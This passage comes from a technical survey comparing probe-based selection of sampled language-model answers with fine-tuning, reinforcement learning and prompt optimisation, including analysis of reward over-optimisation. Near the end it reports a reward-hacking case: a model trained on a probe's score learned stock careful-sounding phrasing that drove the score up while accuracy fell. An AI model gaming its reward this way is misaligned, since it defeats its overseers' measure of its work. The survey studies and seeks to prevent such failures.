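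The probe did much better than the LoRA reward model, which had far more trainable parameters and the same number of samples to choose from. The reward model did worse than greedy decoding. It may have overfitted to the 464 training problems, but other differences could have contributed. It read the last layer instead of layer 26, and it always returned its highest-scoring program, so one badly overrated program could spoil the choice. Later comparisons of hidden-state scorers with reward models, such as those for SWIFT and HSRM, gave mixed results.

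Combining prompting with probing scored six points higher on MBPP than probing alone. The examples in the prompt change what the model writes, and the probe selects among the results. It is unclear whether the examples let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't or only made correct programs more common among the samples.

Prompting gpt-3.5-turbo was harder to beat. With five examples in the prompt, the model reached an accuracy of 0.66 on MBPP and 0.61 on HumanEval. All three probes on Code Llama 70B's hidden states did slightly better on MBPP, but only one did on HumanEval.

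On GSM8K, Code Llama 7B solved 25% of the problems with one random sample, 29% with greedy decoding and 45% with the probe. At least one of 48 samples was correct for 80% of the problems. The comparison omits majority voting, which is easy to apply because the answers are numbers. In an experiment by Orgad and colleagues, voting alone nearly doubled Mistral-7B's accuracy on short arithmetic problems, so it might have achieved much of the probe's gain on GSM8K.

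### Human preferences

For the preference test, Li and colleagues used LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was better than the one people had preferred in the dataset. The other methods start from the same model. One of them, KTO, learns from replies labelled desirable or undesirable and does not need pairs of replies.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.86% |
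| PPO on a fixed dataset | 44.07% |
| DPO | 44.97% |
| Linear probe | 50.10% |
| KTO | 51.46% |
| KTO and linear probe | 55.01% |
| Oracle choosing among 48 replies | 91.59% |

The probe beat DPO by five points with a fifth of the training data that the fine-tuning methods used. DPO, in turn, mostly outperforms hidden-state editing. KTO did slightly better than the probe and needs only one sample per reply. The probe used 48, but about five could give most of its benefit.

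Li and colleagues took the figures for the base models from an earlier paper whose setup they followed. If GPT-4 changed between the two sets of judgements, that change could explain part of the differences.

### How much of the available gain the probe achieved

The share of the available gain that the probe achieved is its gain over one random sample divided by the oracle's, as in the earlier comparison with gpt-3.5-turbo. The last column uses greedy decoding as the baseline instead of one random sample.

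| Task | Share relative to a random sample | Share relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 36% | 21% |
| HumanEval | 19% | 9% |
| GSM8K | 36% | 31% |
| Human preferences | 23% | – |

Most of the possible gain was therefore out of the probe's reach, even on the benchmark whose training problems it had learned from.

The preference figure is harder to interpret because GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. Suppose every sampled reply is worse than the reference reply, but GPT-4 wrongly prefers each sampled reply 5% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least one of 48 replies wins is then $1-0.95^{48}\approx91\%$, almost exactly the reported oracle score. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many sampled replies were better than the reference. But some of the gap between the probe and the oracle may come from judging errors that no selector should try to exploit.

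### Samples and models

A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of samples, and the preference experiment comes closest to this. The win rate rose from 50.1% to 55.0% when the probe chose among KTO's replies instead of the starting model's, so fine-tuning still helped when the number of samples was equal. The code experiment has no such test for the LoRA model, which might have gained as much from 48 samples and a probe as the original model did.

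The models are also old, since Code Llama, LLaMA-7B and this version of gpt-3.5-turbo all date from 2023. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists 88.2% accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any further training. Code Llama 7B reached 45% with 48 samples and a probe. The two evaluations used different prompts, but switching to a newer model of the same size clearly helped more than any adaptation method Li and colleagues tested.

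Selection also has less room to improve newer models on such benchmarks. If a model already solves 88% of the problems, achieving 36% of the available gain adds at most about four percentage points.

### When the extra samples cost more than training

Li and colleagues report that a linear probe trains in a few seconds, while LoRA takes several hours. The probe's cost comes later, because every query needs $k$ answers instead of one. If fine-tuning costs $C$ more than training a probe, and one answer costs $c$, the extra samples use up the saving after

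$$n=\frac{C}{(k-1)\,c}$$

queries.

If fine-tuning takes three GPU-hours (10,800 GPU-seconds) and each answer takes one GPU-second, sampling 48 answers per query instead of one uses as much extra compute as fine-tuning after about 230 queries. With five samples per query, this takes 2,700 queries. These figures are rough, since a longer answer or a larger model changes both the fine-tuning time and the time per answer.

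The GPU time a batch needs also depends on how busy the hardware is. A GPU that would otherwise write one answer at a time has spare capacity, so 48 parallel answers may take far less than 48 times as long. If they took only eight times as long, the break-even point would rise from 230 queries to about 1,540. A busy server has no spare capacity, so the extra samples displace other users' requests.

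Collecting the training data can take more GPU time than fine-tuning. Under the same assumption, sampling 200 programs for each of 464 problems takes 92,800 GPU-seconds, or about 26 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning on the model's successful programs also requires samples, so this step does not necessarily favour either method. But a probe can do well with only 50 training problems, so 10,000 programs (200 for each) may be enough, and generating them would take less than three GPU-hours.

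### Drawing more samples only when they help

Selection needs fewer samples if the user starts with a few and adds more only when they are likely to improve the answer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a version with at most two batches. After the first batch, their method compares the expected improvement from a second with the resources it would use.

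To make scores comparable across prompts, the method replaces the best score so far with its rank $u$, the chance that a new answer to the same prompt would score lower. Since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement from $n$ more answers is

$$\int_u^1(1-t^n)\,dt=1-u-\frac{1-u^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

Four more answers raise $u$ by 0.31 on average if $u=0.5$, but by only 0.02 if $u=0.9$. A user who wants an average gain of at least 0.01 per sample would therefore draw the second batch at $u=0.5$ and stop at $u=0.9$. In practice nobody knows $u$ exactly, so a regression trained on other prompts estimates it from the scores in the first batch.

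Jacobson and colleagues also penalise waiting time. If the first batch was slow, the second will probably be slow too, so the method requires a larger expected improvement before drawing it. In simulations on a preference benchmark, their method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-$k$ with a lower total penalty for samples and waiting time.

A probe trained on comparisons can supply the scores, because $u$ depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank. But $u$ can be high even when every answer is wrong, so a probe trained to predict the reward would give a better rule when the answers are programs that pass or fail their tests.

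### Training on the selected answers

Distilling the probe's selections into the model can remove the repeated cost of sampling. Li and colleagues suggest this as future work.

A service that already uses a probe collects training data as it runs. After 5,000 queries it has 5,000 selected answers, and fine-tuning on them takes only the three GPU-hours assumed above. If the fine-tuned model's answers are as good as the selected ones, using it instead of selection saves that much compute over the next 230 queries.

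However, fine-tuning may not recover all of the probe's gain. The LoRA baseline in *Q-Probe* is a form of distillation with a perfect selector, because it trained only on programs that had passed their tests. It raised greedy accuracy on MBPP from 0.38 to 0.42, while the probe reached 0.46. Distilling a probe's choices also trains the model to repeat the probe's mistakes. Distillation is mainly useful for prompts without tests or human labels, where the probe's selected answers are the only training signal available.

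### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

Recent work has fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models with even fewer trainable numbers than a linear probe has. Morris and colleagues start from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix $W$, which splits it into directions ordered by strength. They keep the strongest $r$ directions and form the adapted matrix

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

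Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the decomposition, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix of size $r\times r$. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which all the layers can share, so 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, can modify the whole model. Morris and colleagues call the method TinyLoRA.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91% of GSM8K problems with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached 83% and 84%.

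The accuracy gained on GSM8K by training the 13 parameters depends on the baseline. The paper's text puts the untrained model's accuracy at 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. Its main results table lists 88.2% for the same model, which would reduce the gain to about three points and mean that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The table takes its baselines from another study, so differences in evaluation may explain the conflict, but the result is weaker than it first appears.

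The results on harder problems are more convincing. After training on MATH problems, the same model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. Training 13 parameters therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) helps explain why such small updates can work. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most about one bit of information per answer, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, at rank 1, has about three million parameters, which is more than enough to store this information. In the experiments, it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning as well as full fine-tuning did.

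Supervised fine-tuning provides information with every token, so a large dataset can exceed what a small LoRA can store. Thinking Machines found that training becomes less efficient when this happens. It also found that LoRA performed worse when applied only to the attention blocks, and that its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A poorly configured LoRA can therefore be a weak baseline.

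Both papers fit the hypothesis behind Q-Probe that adaptation mainly draws out abilities the model already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that their updates may mainly change the style of an answer, for instance by making it longer. But their experiments cover only mathematics, and Llama models responded much less to very small updates than Qwen models did. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

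Training can take a lot of computation even when it changes few parameters. To train on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues made three passes through 7,500 problems with four answers each, generating 90,000 answers in total. A 48-sample probe would need that much extra sampling for about 1,900 queries. For the MATH example in *LoRA Without Regret*, the equivalent is about 6,800 queries. LoRA also saves only about a third of the arithmetic in each training pass, because it doesn't compute a gradient for the full weight matrices.

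An even simpler change adds a fixed, learned vector to the hidden state at each layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, this means 131,072 trained parameters. Reinforcement learning can train these steering vectors just as it trains weights. Unlike RE-Control, this method needs no gradient steps while the model writes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites work by Venhoff and colleagues, who used steering vectors to show that directions associated with reasoning already exist in base models. On that account, further training teaches a model when to use them.

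### Optimising the prompt

In the main code experiment, five examples in the prompt worked as well as LoRA. Li and colleagues cite a broader comparison by Mosbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning did better, so the tie may be due to the small training set.

A program can also search for better instructions. GEPA, for example, has a language model read records of earlier attempts, including any error messages, and rewrite the prompt to correct the faults. It keeps several prompts that do well on different training examples. Error messages contain more information than a pass-or-fail reward, so this kind of search can help when feedback is detailed but scarce.

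Prompt optimisation requires computation before deployment, much as training does. Afterwards, the model needs to generate only one answer per query, although a long prompt takes time to process. The optimised prompt is also text that a person can read and edit. A better prompt changes the base distribution, so it can make correct answers more common among the samples from which a probe chooses.

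### Does reinforcement learning exceed the base model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. It raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. The answer affects how much a selector could achieve without changing the weights.

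*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few samples, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with $k=128$ samples.

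As a simple example of how the curves can cross, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.40. With 48 samples, however, the base model reaches 0.81, while the trained model can't exceed 0.50. If a fairly good probe selected from those 48 samples and achieved 36% of the possible gain from 0.16 to 0.81, the base model would score about 0.39, roughly matching one sample from the trained model.

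Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A perfect selector choosing among 256 samples from the base model would therefore beat training by more than 40 points, but a real selector would gain much less.

Some of the base model's successes could have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared on code, where passing all the tests by chance is unlikely. A reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts a mathematics answer as correct only if a verifier also accepts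 its reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Lucky guesses may therefore matter more on some benchmarks than the hand checks suggest, though this result depends on the verifier's accuracy.

Other replies report problems that became solvable only after training. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a vision-language model on mazes. On mazes with at least five steps and two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes and some that were more complex than any in its training data. Training on easier problems can change how a model answers harder ones, even if it has never sampled a correct answer to them, but a selector can't improve in a comparable way because the model stays frozen.

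The effect of training also depends on the difficulty of the problems and the length of the run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of solvable problems and longer training can widen it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that with longer training, in a project called ProRL, this range kept expanding on some difficult tasks but plateaued on others.

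Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. They point out that GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled answer fails. A probe trained with a policy-gradient loss gets none either, for the same reason. To address this, their method adds solutions written by a teacher model to a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, then continues with reinforcement learning. The result is strong evidence for combining teacher solutions with reinforcement learning, but not for reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands the range of problems a model can solve.

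The token limit matters as well as the sampling budget, because a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before answering. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. It divided the gains into those from finishing within the limit, those from answering more reliably, and those from solving problems that the original model had finished and answered wrongly in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, in which only the original model solved a problem that the trained model had finished and answered wrongly every time, this last group added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Some of the other gains disappeared when the original models had a higher token limit. On problems where the trained models scored 0.68 and the original models 0.44 with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the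 original models scored 0.80 with a limit of 64,000.

Yang's figures fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, though the starting models had already learned from stronger ones, which may have left less to discover. The wider dispute remains open, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the conflicting results. The evidence shows that large gains in pass@1 often occur with little or no gain in pass@$k$ at large $k$, and that how far reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities depends on the training method and task. It does not support a general rule that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model.

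Losing rare solutions can seriously weaken selection. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that repeated sampling and reranking are most useful on problems that a model solves only occasionally. If training removes those occasional successes, a probe has no correct answers to select. A model trained for single answers is therefore not always the best generator to pair with a selector.

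### Choosing a method

The simplest methods should be tried first. Greedy decoding and a few good examples in the prompt need no training, and majority voting works when many answers can match exactly. If a clear gap remains between pass@1 and pass@$k$, a probe is a good next step for a task with a small labelled dataset and a modest number of queries. A probe is also useful when a user can read the model's hidden states but cannot change its weights.

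Fine-tuning is usually better for a system that will answer many thousands of queries or has to respond quickly with limited hardware. Reinforcement learning suits tasks that have a reliable automatic reward and that the model already solves some of the time. If correct answers are too rare to appear among the samples, solutions from people or a stronger model are more promising than a probe or ordinary reinforcement learning. When a provider allows only text input and output, prompt optimisation may be the only way to adapt the generator itself, although another model can still score its answers.

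These methods can often be combined. A probe improved both the five-example prompt and the KTO model, and a user can add one whenever there is enough compute to generate extra samples. It is unclear whether the probe needs new training each time the generator changes. Bangera and Gupta trained probes to detect arithmetic errors at 13 stages of reinforcement learning in a one-billion-parameter model. The AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, and they infer that a probe from the base model should work on later versions. But they trained a new probe at every stage and did not test an old one on a later model. Training could change which direction of the hidden state encodes the information, and an old probe would then fail to detect it.

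## When the score stops tracking the reward

Choosing the highest-scoring answer raises the reward only if higher-scoring answers also tend to have higher rewards. Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on a learned score that the true reward levels off or falls. Many papers call this reward hacking. It is easy to miss because the score keeps rising.

Random errors in the score make selection less effective but don't necessarily make it harmful. Answers unlike the probe's training data are more dangerous, because the probe may score some of them far too high, and a larger batch is more likely to contain such an answer. The risk is greatest when the model is trained to raise the probe's score, since it can then learn to write answers that the probe scores too high.

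### Random noise

Suppose an answer's score is its reward plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2. If $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal variables, the highest of $k$ scores averages $\sqrt2\,m_k$. Reward and error contribute equally to the score, so an answer with score $s$ has an expected reward of $s/2$. The expected reward of the selected answer is therefore

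$$\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt2\,m_k=\frac{m_k}{\sqrt2}.$$

The gain is 0.73 at $k=4$, 1.25 at $k=16$ and 1.66 at $k=64$, in standard deviations of the reward. It grows more slowly as $k$ increases, because $m_k$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log k}$, but it never falls. For other amounts of normal noise, the gain is $\rho\,m_k$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and reward among answers to the same prompt. Noise of this kind only makes selection less efficient. The score in the example needs nine samples to match a perfect score with four.

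The winning score also overstates the selected answer's reward. At $k=64$, the selected answer scores 3.31 above the average, and half of that is error. The gap between score and reward widens as $k$ grows, even though every extra sample still raises the expected reward, so a widening gap doesn't show that the reward is falling.

### Rare, large errors

The result depends on how quickly the tails of the normal distribution shrink. For a score of 10, a reward of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a reward of 0 with an error of 10. If the errors have heavier tails than the rewards, an extreme score is more likely to come from one huge error, and the answer is probably ordinary. Larger batches produce more extreme winning scores, so in this case the winner's expected reward eventually drops back towards the average.

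Systematic errors can have the same effect. Suppose a probe ranks answers perfectly, except that 1% of them have some feature, such as an especially confident tone, that gives them a higher score than all the others regardless of their reward. Selection then returns the best of the $k$ samples unless at least one has the feature, in which case it returns an answer of average quality. The expected gain is therefore $0.99^k\,m_k$.

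| Samples $k$ | Perfect score | Score with normal noise | Score that overrates 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

The gain in the last column peaks at just over 20 samples. If the overrated answers were worse than average, a large enough batch would do worse than a single sample. The probes that Q-Probe trained with squared error showed a mild decline of this kind.

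These two flawed scores also show that accuracy on pairs of answers is a poor guide to selection. The score with normal noise puts two random answers in the right order 75% of the time, while the score that overrates 1% of answers orders them correctly 99% of the time. The second score selects much better answers than the first at $k=4$ but far worse ones at $k=256$. Tests of a selector should therefore use as many samples as it will have in practice.

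### How much error selection can tolerate

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives guarantees that hold for any pattern of errors. It measures the quality of a score by $\varepsilon^2$, the score's mean squared error on the base model's answers. Best-of-$k$ is at most $k$ times as likely as the base model to return any given answer, because one of the $k$ samples has to be that answer. The mean squared error on the selected answers is therefore at most $k\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of the error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt k$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this limit is 0.1 at $k=4$ and 0.35 at $k=48$. At $k=400$ it reaches 1, the full range of the reward, and so no longer guarantees anything.

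Their bound on how far best-of-$k$ falls short of a better policy is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{k}+\varepsilon\sqrt k,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ measures coverage, which for a pass-or-fail task can be taken as one over the base model's success rate. The first term shrinks as good answers become more likely to be among the samples, while the second grows with the risk of choosing an overrated one. The best $k$ is roughly proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the guarantee gets weaker beyond that.

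Huang and colleagues also construct worst-case problems in which best-of-$k$ actually loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt k$. With normally distributed noise, however, the reward never falls as $k$ grows, however large $\varepsilon$ is. Whether more samples will help therefore depends on how many answers are badly overrated, which the average size of the errors doesn't determine.

The same study proves that no selection rule can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$, so a better rule cannot fully make up for an inaccurate score or for a model that rarely writes good answers.

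Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, on scaling laws for the over-optimisation of reward models, as an earlier example of rewards that rise and then fall. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, Phi-3-Mini answered mathematics and science questions, and four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters each chose among 8,192 answers. On GSM8K, selection with the smallest reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while selection with the largest raised it by 13.1%.

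### Limiting the influence of the score

One remedy is pessimism, which means giving less credit to high scores that may be wrong. Huang and colleagues replace the exponential weight of softmax selection with

$$w(a)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{Q(x,a)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. This rule is optimal when a different measure of distance, the $\chi^2$-divergence, takes the place of the KL divergence. It estimates $\lambda$ from the sampled answers and then uses rejection sampling.

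The weight now grows in proportion to the score, which limits the damage one scoring error can do. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, exponential weights can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the base model, while the new weights can make it at most 11 times as likely. In the earlier example with completions A, B and C, the softmax limit at this $\beta$ returns the top-scoring C 99% of the time. The new rule returns C 67% of the time and B the other 33%. This protects the user if C's score is a mistake, but if the score is right, the user gets a worse answer a third of the time.

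With a suitable $\beta$, the rule matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken that guarantee. The policy that softmax selection approaches can fail to meet the guarantee whatever the value of $\beta$. That policy maximises the score minus a KL penalty, which doesn't ensure the best protection against errors in the score.

The practical gains were smaller than the theory might suggest. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the pessimistic rule turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. Even with the best $\beta$ that Huang and colleagues tried, it beat best-of-8,192 in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, often by less than the margin of error. They suspect the differences were small because the rewards were pass-or-fail, and best-of-$k$ is already close to optimal on such tasks if $k$ is well chosen.

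Choosing $k$ carefully is therefore a serious alternative to a new selection rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too strongly must lower the true reward. It also introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best setting of a selection method, such as the number of samples. Such a search needs some true rewards, because the score keeps rising after the true reward peaks. For the score that overrates 1% of answers, the search would stop at a little over 20 samples.

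### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adjust the score of each answer individually. They take a hidden state $T(x,a)$ from inside a frozen reward model and train a second network, $P$, to predict it for ordinary answers from the generator. If $P$ predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike the ones it trained on. The adjusted score is

$$Q(x,a)-\lambda\,\|P(x,a)-T(x,a)\|^2,$$

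and the method returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training $P$ requires prompts but no labels.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and OASST was the reward model in most tests. Yu and colleagues trained $P$ only on GSM8K, so the other two datasets test whether the penalty carries over to new kinds of question. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $k$, followed by the accuracy at $k=512$.

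| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. According to the text, accuracy rises at every $k$ tested, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

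The middle row suggests another explanation for the benefit. Choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model's score, beat the reward model on all three datasets and beat the combination on two. Much of the improvement may come from returning typical answers, which tend to follow the required format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 for a question about laundry was long, had the wrong result and ignored the format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Penalising unfamiliar answers could worsen results on a task where the best answers are unusual.

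Two further experiments changed $P$, and both changes made the penalty less effective. When $P$ predicted the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy at $k=512$ never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method. Larger versions of $P$ predicted the hidden states better but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted the hidden states of unusual answers well.

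Yu and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which each answer is a vector of features and the true reward is linear in those features, as a Q-probe's score is. Under conditions on the reward, the model and the predictor, they prove that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-$k$ by an amount that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log k}$. They also prove that the remaining shortfall becomes negligible compared with the best reward among the samples.

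The noise calculation shows where such a gap can come from. If the features are normally distributed, a linear score with some wrong coefficients has a correlation $\rho$ with the reward. Best-of-$k$ then gains $\rho\,m_k$ and a perfect selector gains $m_k$, so the difference grows like $\sqrt{\log k}$. A penalty can close this gap only if it is large in the directions where the score is wrong and small where the score is right. Real hidden states are not guaranteed to behave this way. The experiments covered only reward models, but the method would be easy to try with a Q-probe, using the generator's hidden states as the target for $P$.

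### Declining to answer

Selection always returns something, even when every sample is bad. A probe trained on comparisons can't detect this, because its scores have no fixed zero. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve the problem by changing the labels. People who compare answers may also reject all of them, and this outside option gets a score of 0. When someone sees $J$ answers, the probability of choosing answer $i$ is

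$$\frac{\exp R(x,a_i)}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\exp R(x,a_j)}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents the outside option. A positive score now means that people would accept the answer more than half the time if they saw it alone.

A system can then draw samples in small batches, stop once an answer passes the threshold, and decline or pass the question to a person if none does. On a sentiment task based on IMDB film reviews, ordinary best-of-$k$ let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers with 32 samples as with 1. A calibrated threshold reduced the number of unacceptable answers by 70%. A looser setting, meant to save time, made generation 22% faster on average.

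The threshold has to account for the number of samples. Suppose a prompt is so hard that every answer is bad, and a bad answer passes the threshold 2% of the time. With 32 independent samples, at least one passes 48% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 2%, each bad answer could pass only about 0.06% of the time. Splitting the samples into batches doesn't remove this problem, since each batch is another chance to accept a bad answer.

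### Benchmark accuracy and selection

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give real examples of accurate scorers that don't select well. They trained linear probes on frozen vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each probe scores the hidden state averaged over an answer's tokens. Each training pair was a caption from the web and a damaged copy, often with one fact changed, such as "red fence" to "blue fence".

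Two probes trained on different parts of these data scored 59.7% and 60.3% on a benchmark of human preferences. On a second benchmark, one was 6.4 points better at recognising hallucinations (false statements about the image), and the other was 6.6 points better on reasoning. Overall accuracy can therefore hide which errors a probe can detect.

Benchmark scores also failed to predict best-of-16 results. A probe on an eight-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on the second benchmark, compared with 66.9% for a probe on a two-billion-parameter model. But on a set of hard questions, the smaller model's probe beat majority voting by 10.8 points, while the larger model's probe beat it by 7.2. Choosing the answer with the highest likelihood, which requires no training, beat majority voting by 9.2 points. Majority voting did better than the probes on two standard sets of questions, where agreement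 among the samples was a good sign of correctness.

Training on the generator's own mistakes worked better for captions. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled answers from the models they wanted to improve, labelled them with automatic checks, and trained a new probe on 3,462 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. The answers it selected had a hallucinated-object rate 5.1 percentage points lower than greedy decoding's, while the earlier probes had barely improved on greedy decoding. But its accuracy on the second benchmark was 61.5%, lower than either earlier probe's. The researchers used the same measure of hallucinated objects to label the training data and to test the probe, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

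The approach also worked for generated images. Using a probe trained on the generator's own successes and failures to choose among 12 images raised the share that passed an automatic check by 5.4 percentage points over random choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

A probe can learn the wrong preference even when its training pairs include the generator's answers. When Li, Fan and colleagues trained a probe to prefer human captions to the model's captions of the same images, the probe selected captions with more hallucinations in every test. Human captions also differ from the model's in style and length, and the probe had apparently learned those differences. Comparing two answers from the same model removes most of these differences, which is an advantage of training a Q-probe on the frozen model's own samples.

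### Training a model on a probe's score

When a probe only selects answers, its score doesn't affect how the model generates them. Reinforcement learning removes that protection by making high-scoring answers more common with each training step, so a flaw that raises the score only slightly at first can become frequent.

Training the model on a different reward does less harm to a probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe on a small model and used it on the same model after reinforcement learning with true rewards. The old probe had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe trained on the later model, and its best-of-16 accuracy was 1.8 points lower. The old probe remained useful after the generator changed, at least in this case.

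Their work is a student project from a Stanford course and has not been peer reviewed. Its main experiments use a model with only half a billion parameters on the number puzzle CountDown. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

But when the same kind of probe supplied the reward for 100 steps of training, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy held steady for about the first 20 steps, so a trial that short would not have shown the decline. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell by 31 points. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, also ended with a score of 0.99 and lower accuracy.

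In that second run, the model had learned to sound careful. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase or layout, including "step by step" and numbered lists. In the model trained with true rewards, 15% of answers contained at least three of these, and they were a moderate sign of correctness. In the model trained on the probe's score, every answer contained at least three, and they were almost no help in predicting correctness. For example, when asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, this model said it would give a step-by-step analysis but used 97 twice.

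The results also suggest that training changed how the model used the probe's direction in its hidden states. Before training, adding that direction had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, adding it at one of three strengths raised accuracy by 8 points compared with a random direction. The evidence is weak, because this is a difference of eight answers in about 97 test cases, and the effect reversed at a higher strength.

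Some other uses of a probe during training should be safer, such as supplying the baseline that many reinforcement learning methods subtract from each reward. If the baseline for one answer depends only on the other answers to the prompt, it leaves the average gradient unchanged, so training does not push the model towards high probe scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy make this argument but did not run the experiment, so their claim that the method is stable is theoretical. A poor baseline could still make training noisier.

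Neither of the two tested ways of combining the probe with true rewards caused a collapse. The first multiplied the two, so a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. The second used true rewards but trained the model on only the four highest-scoring answers in each group of eight. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% and 59.8% respectively, compared with 58.3% for true rewards alone, but neither difference was statistically significant when the analysis counted one answer per problem. Both methods require a way to check answers, and a probe is most attractive as a reward when there is none.

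### A case where probe rewards worked

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to state fewer falsehoods in long answers, which are expensive to check. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

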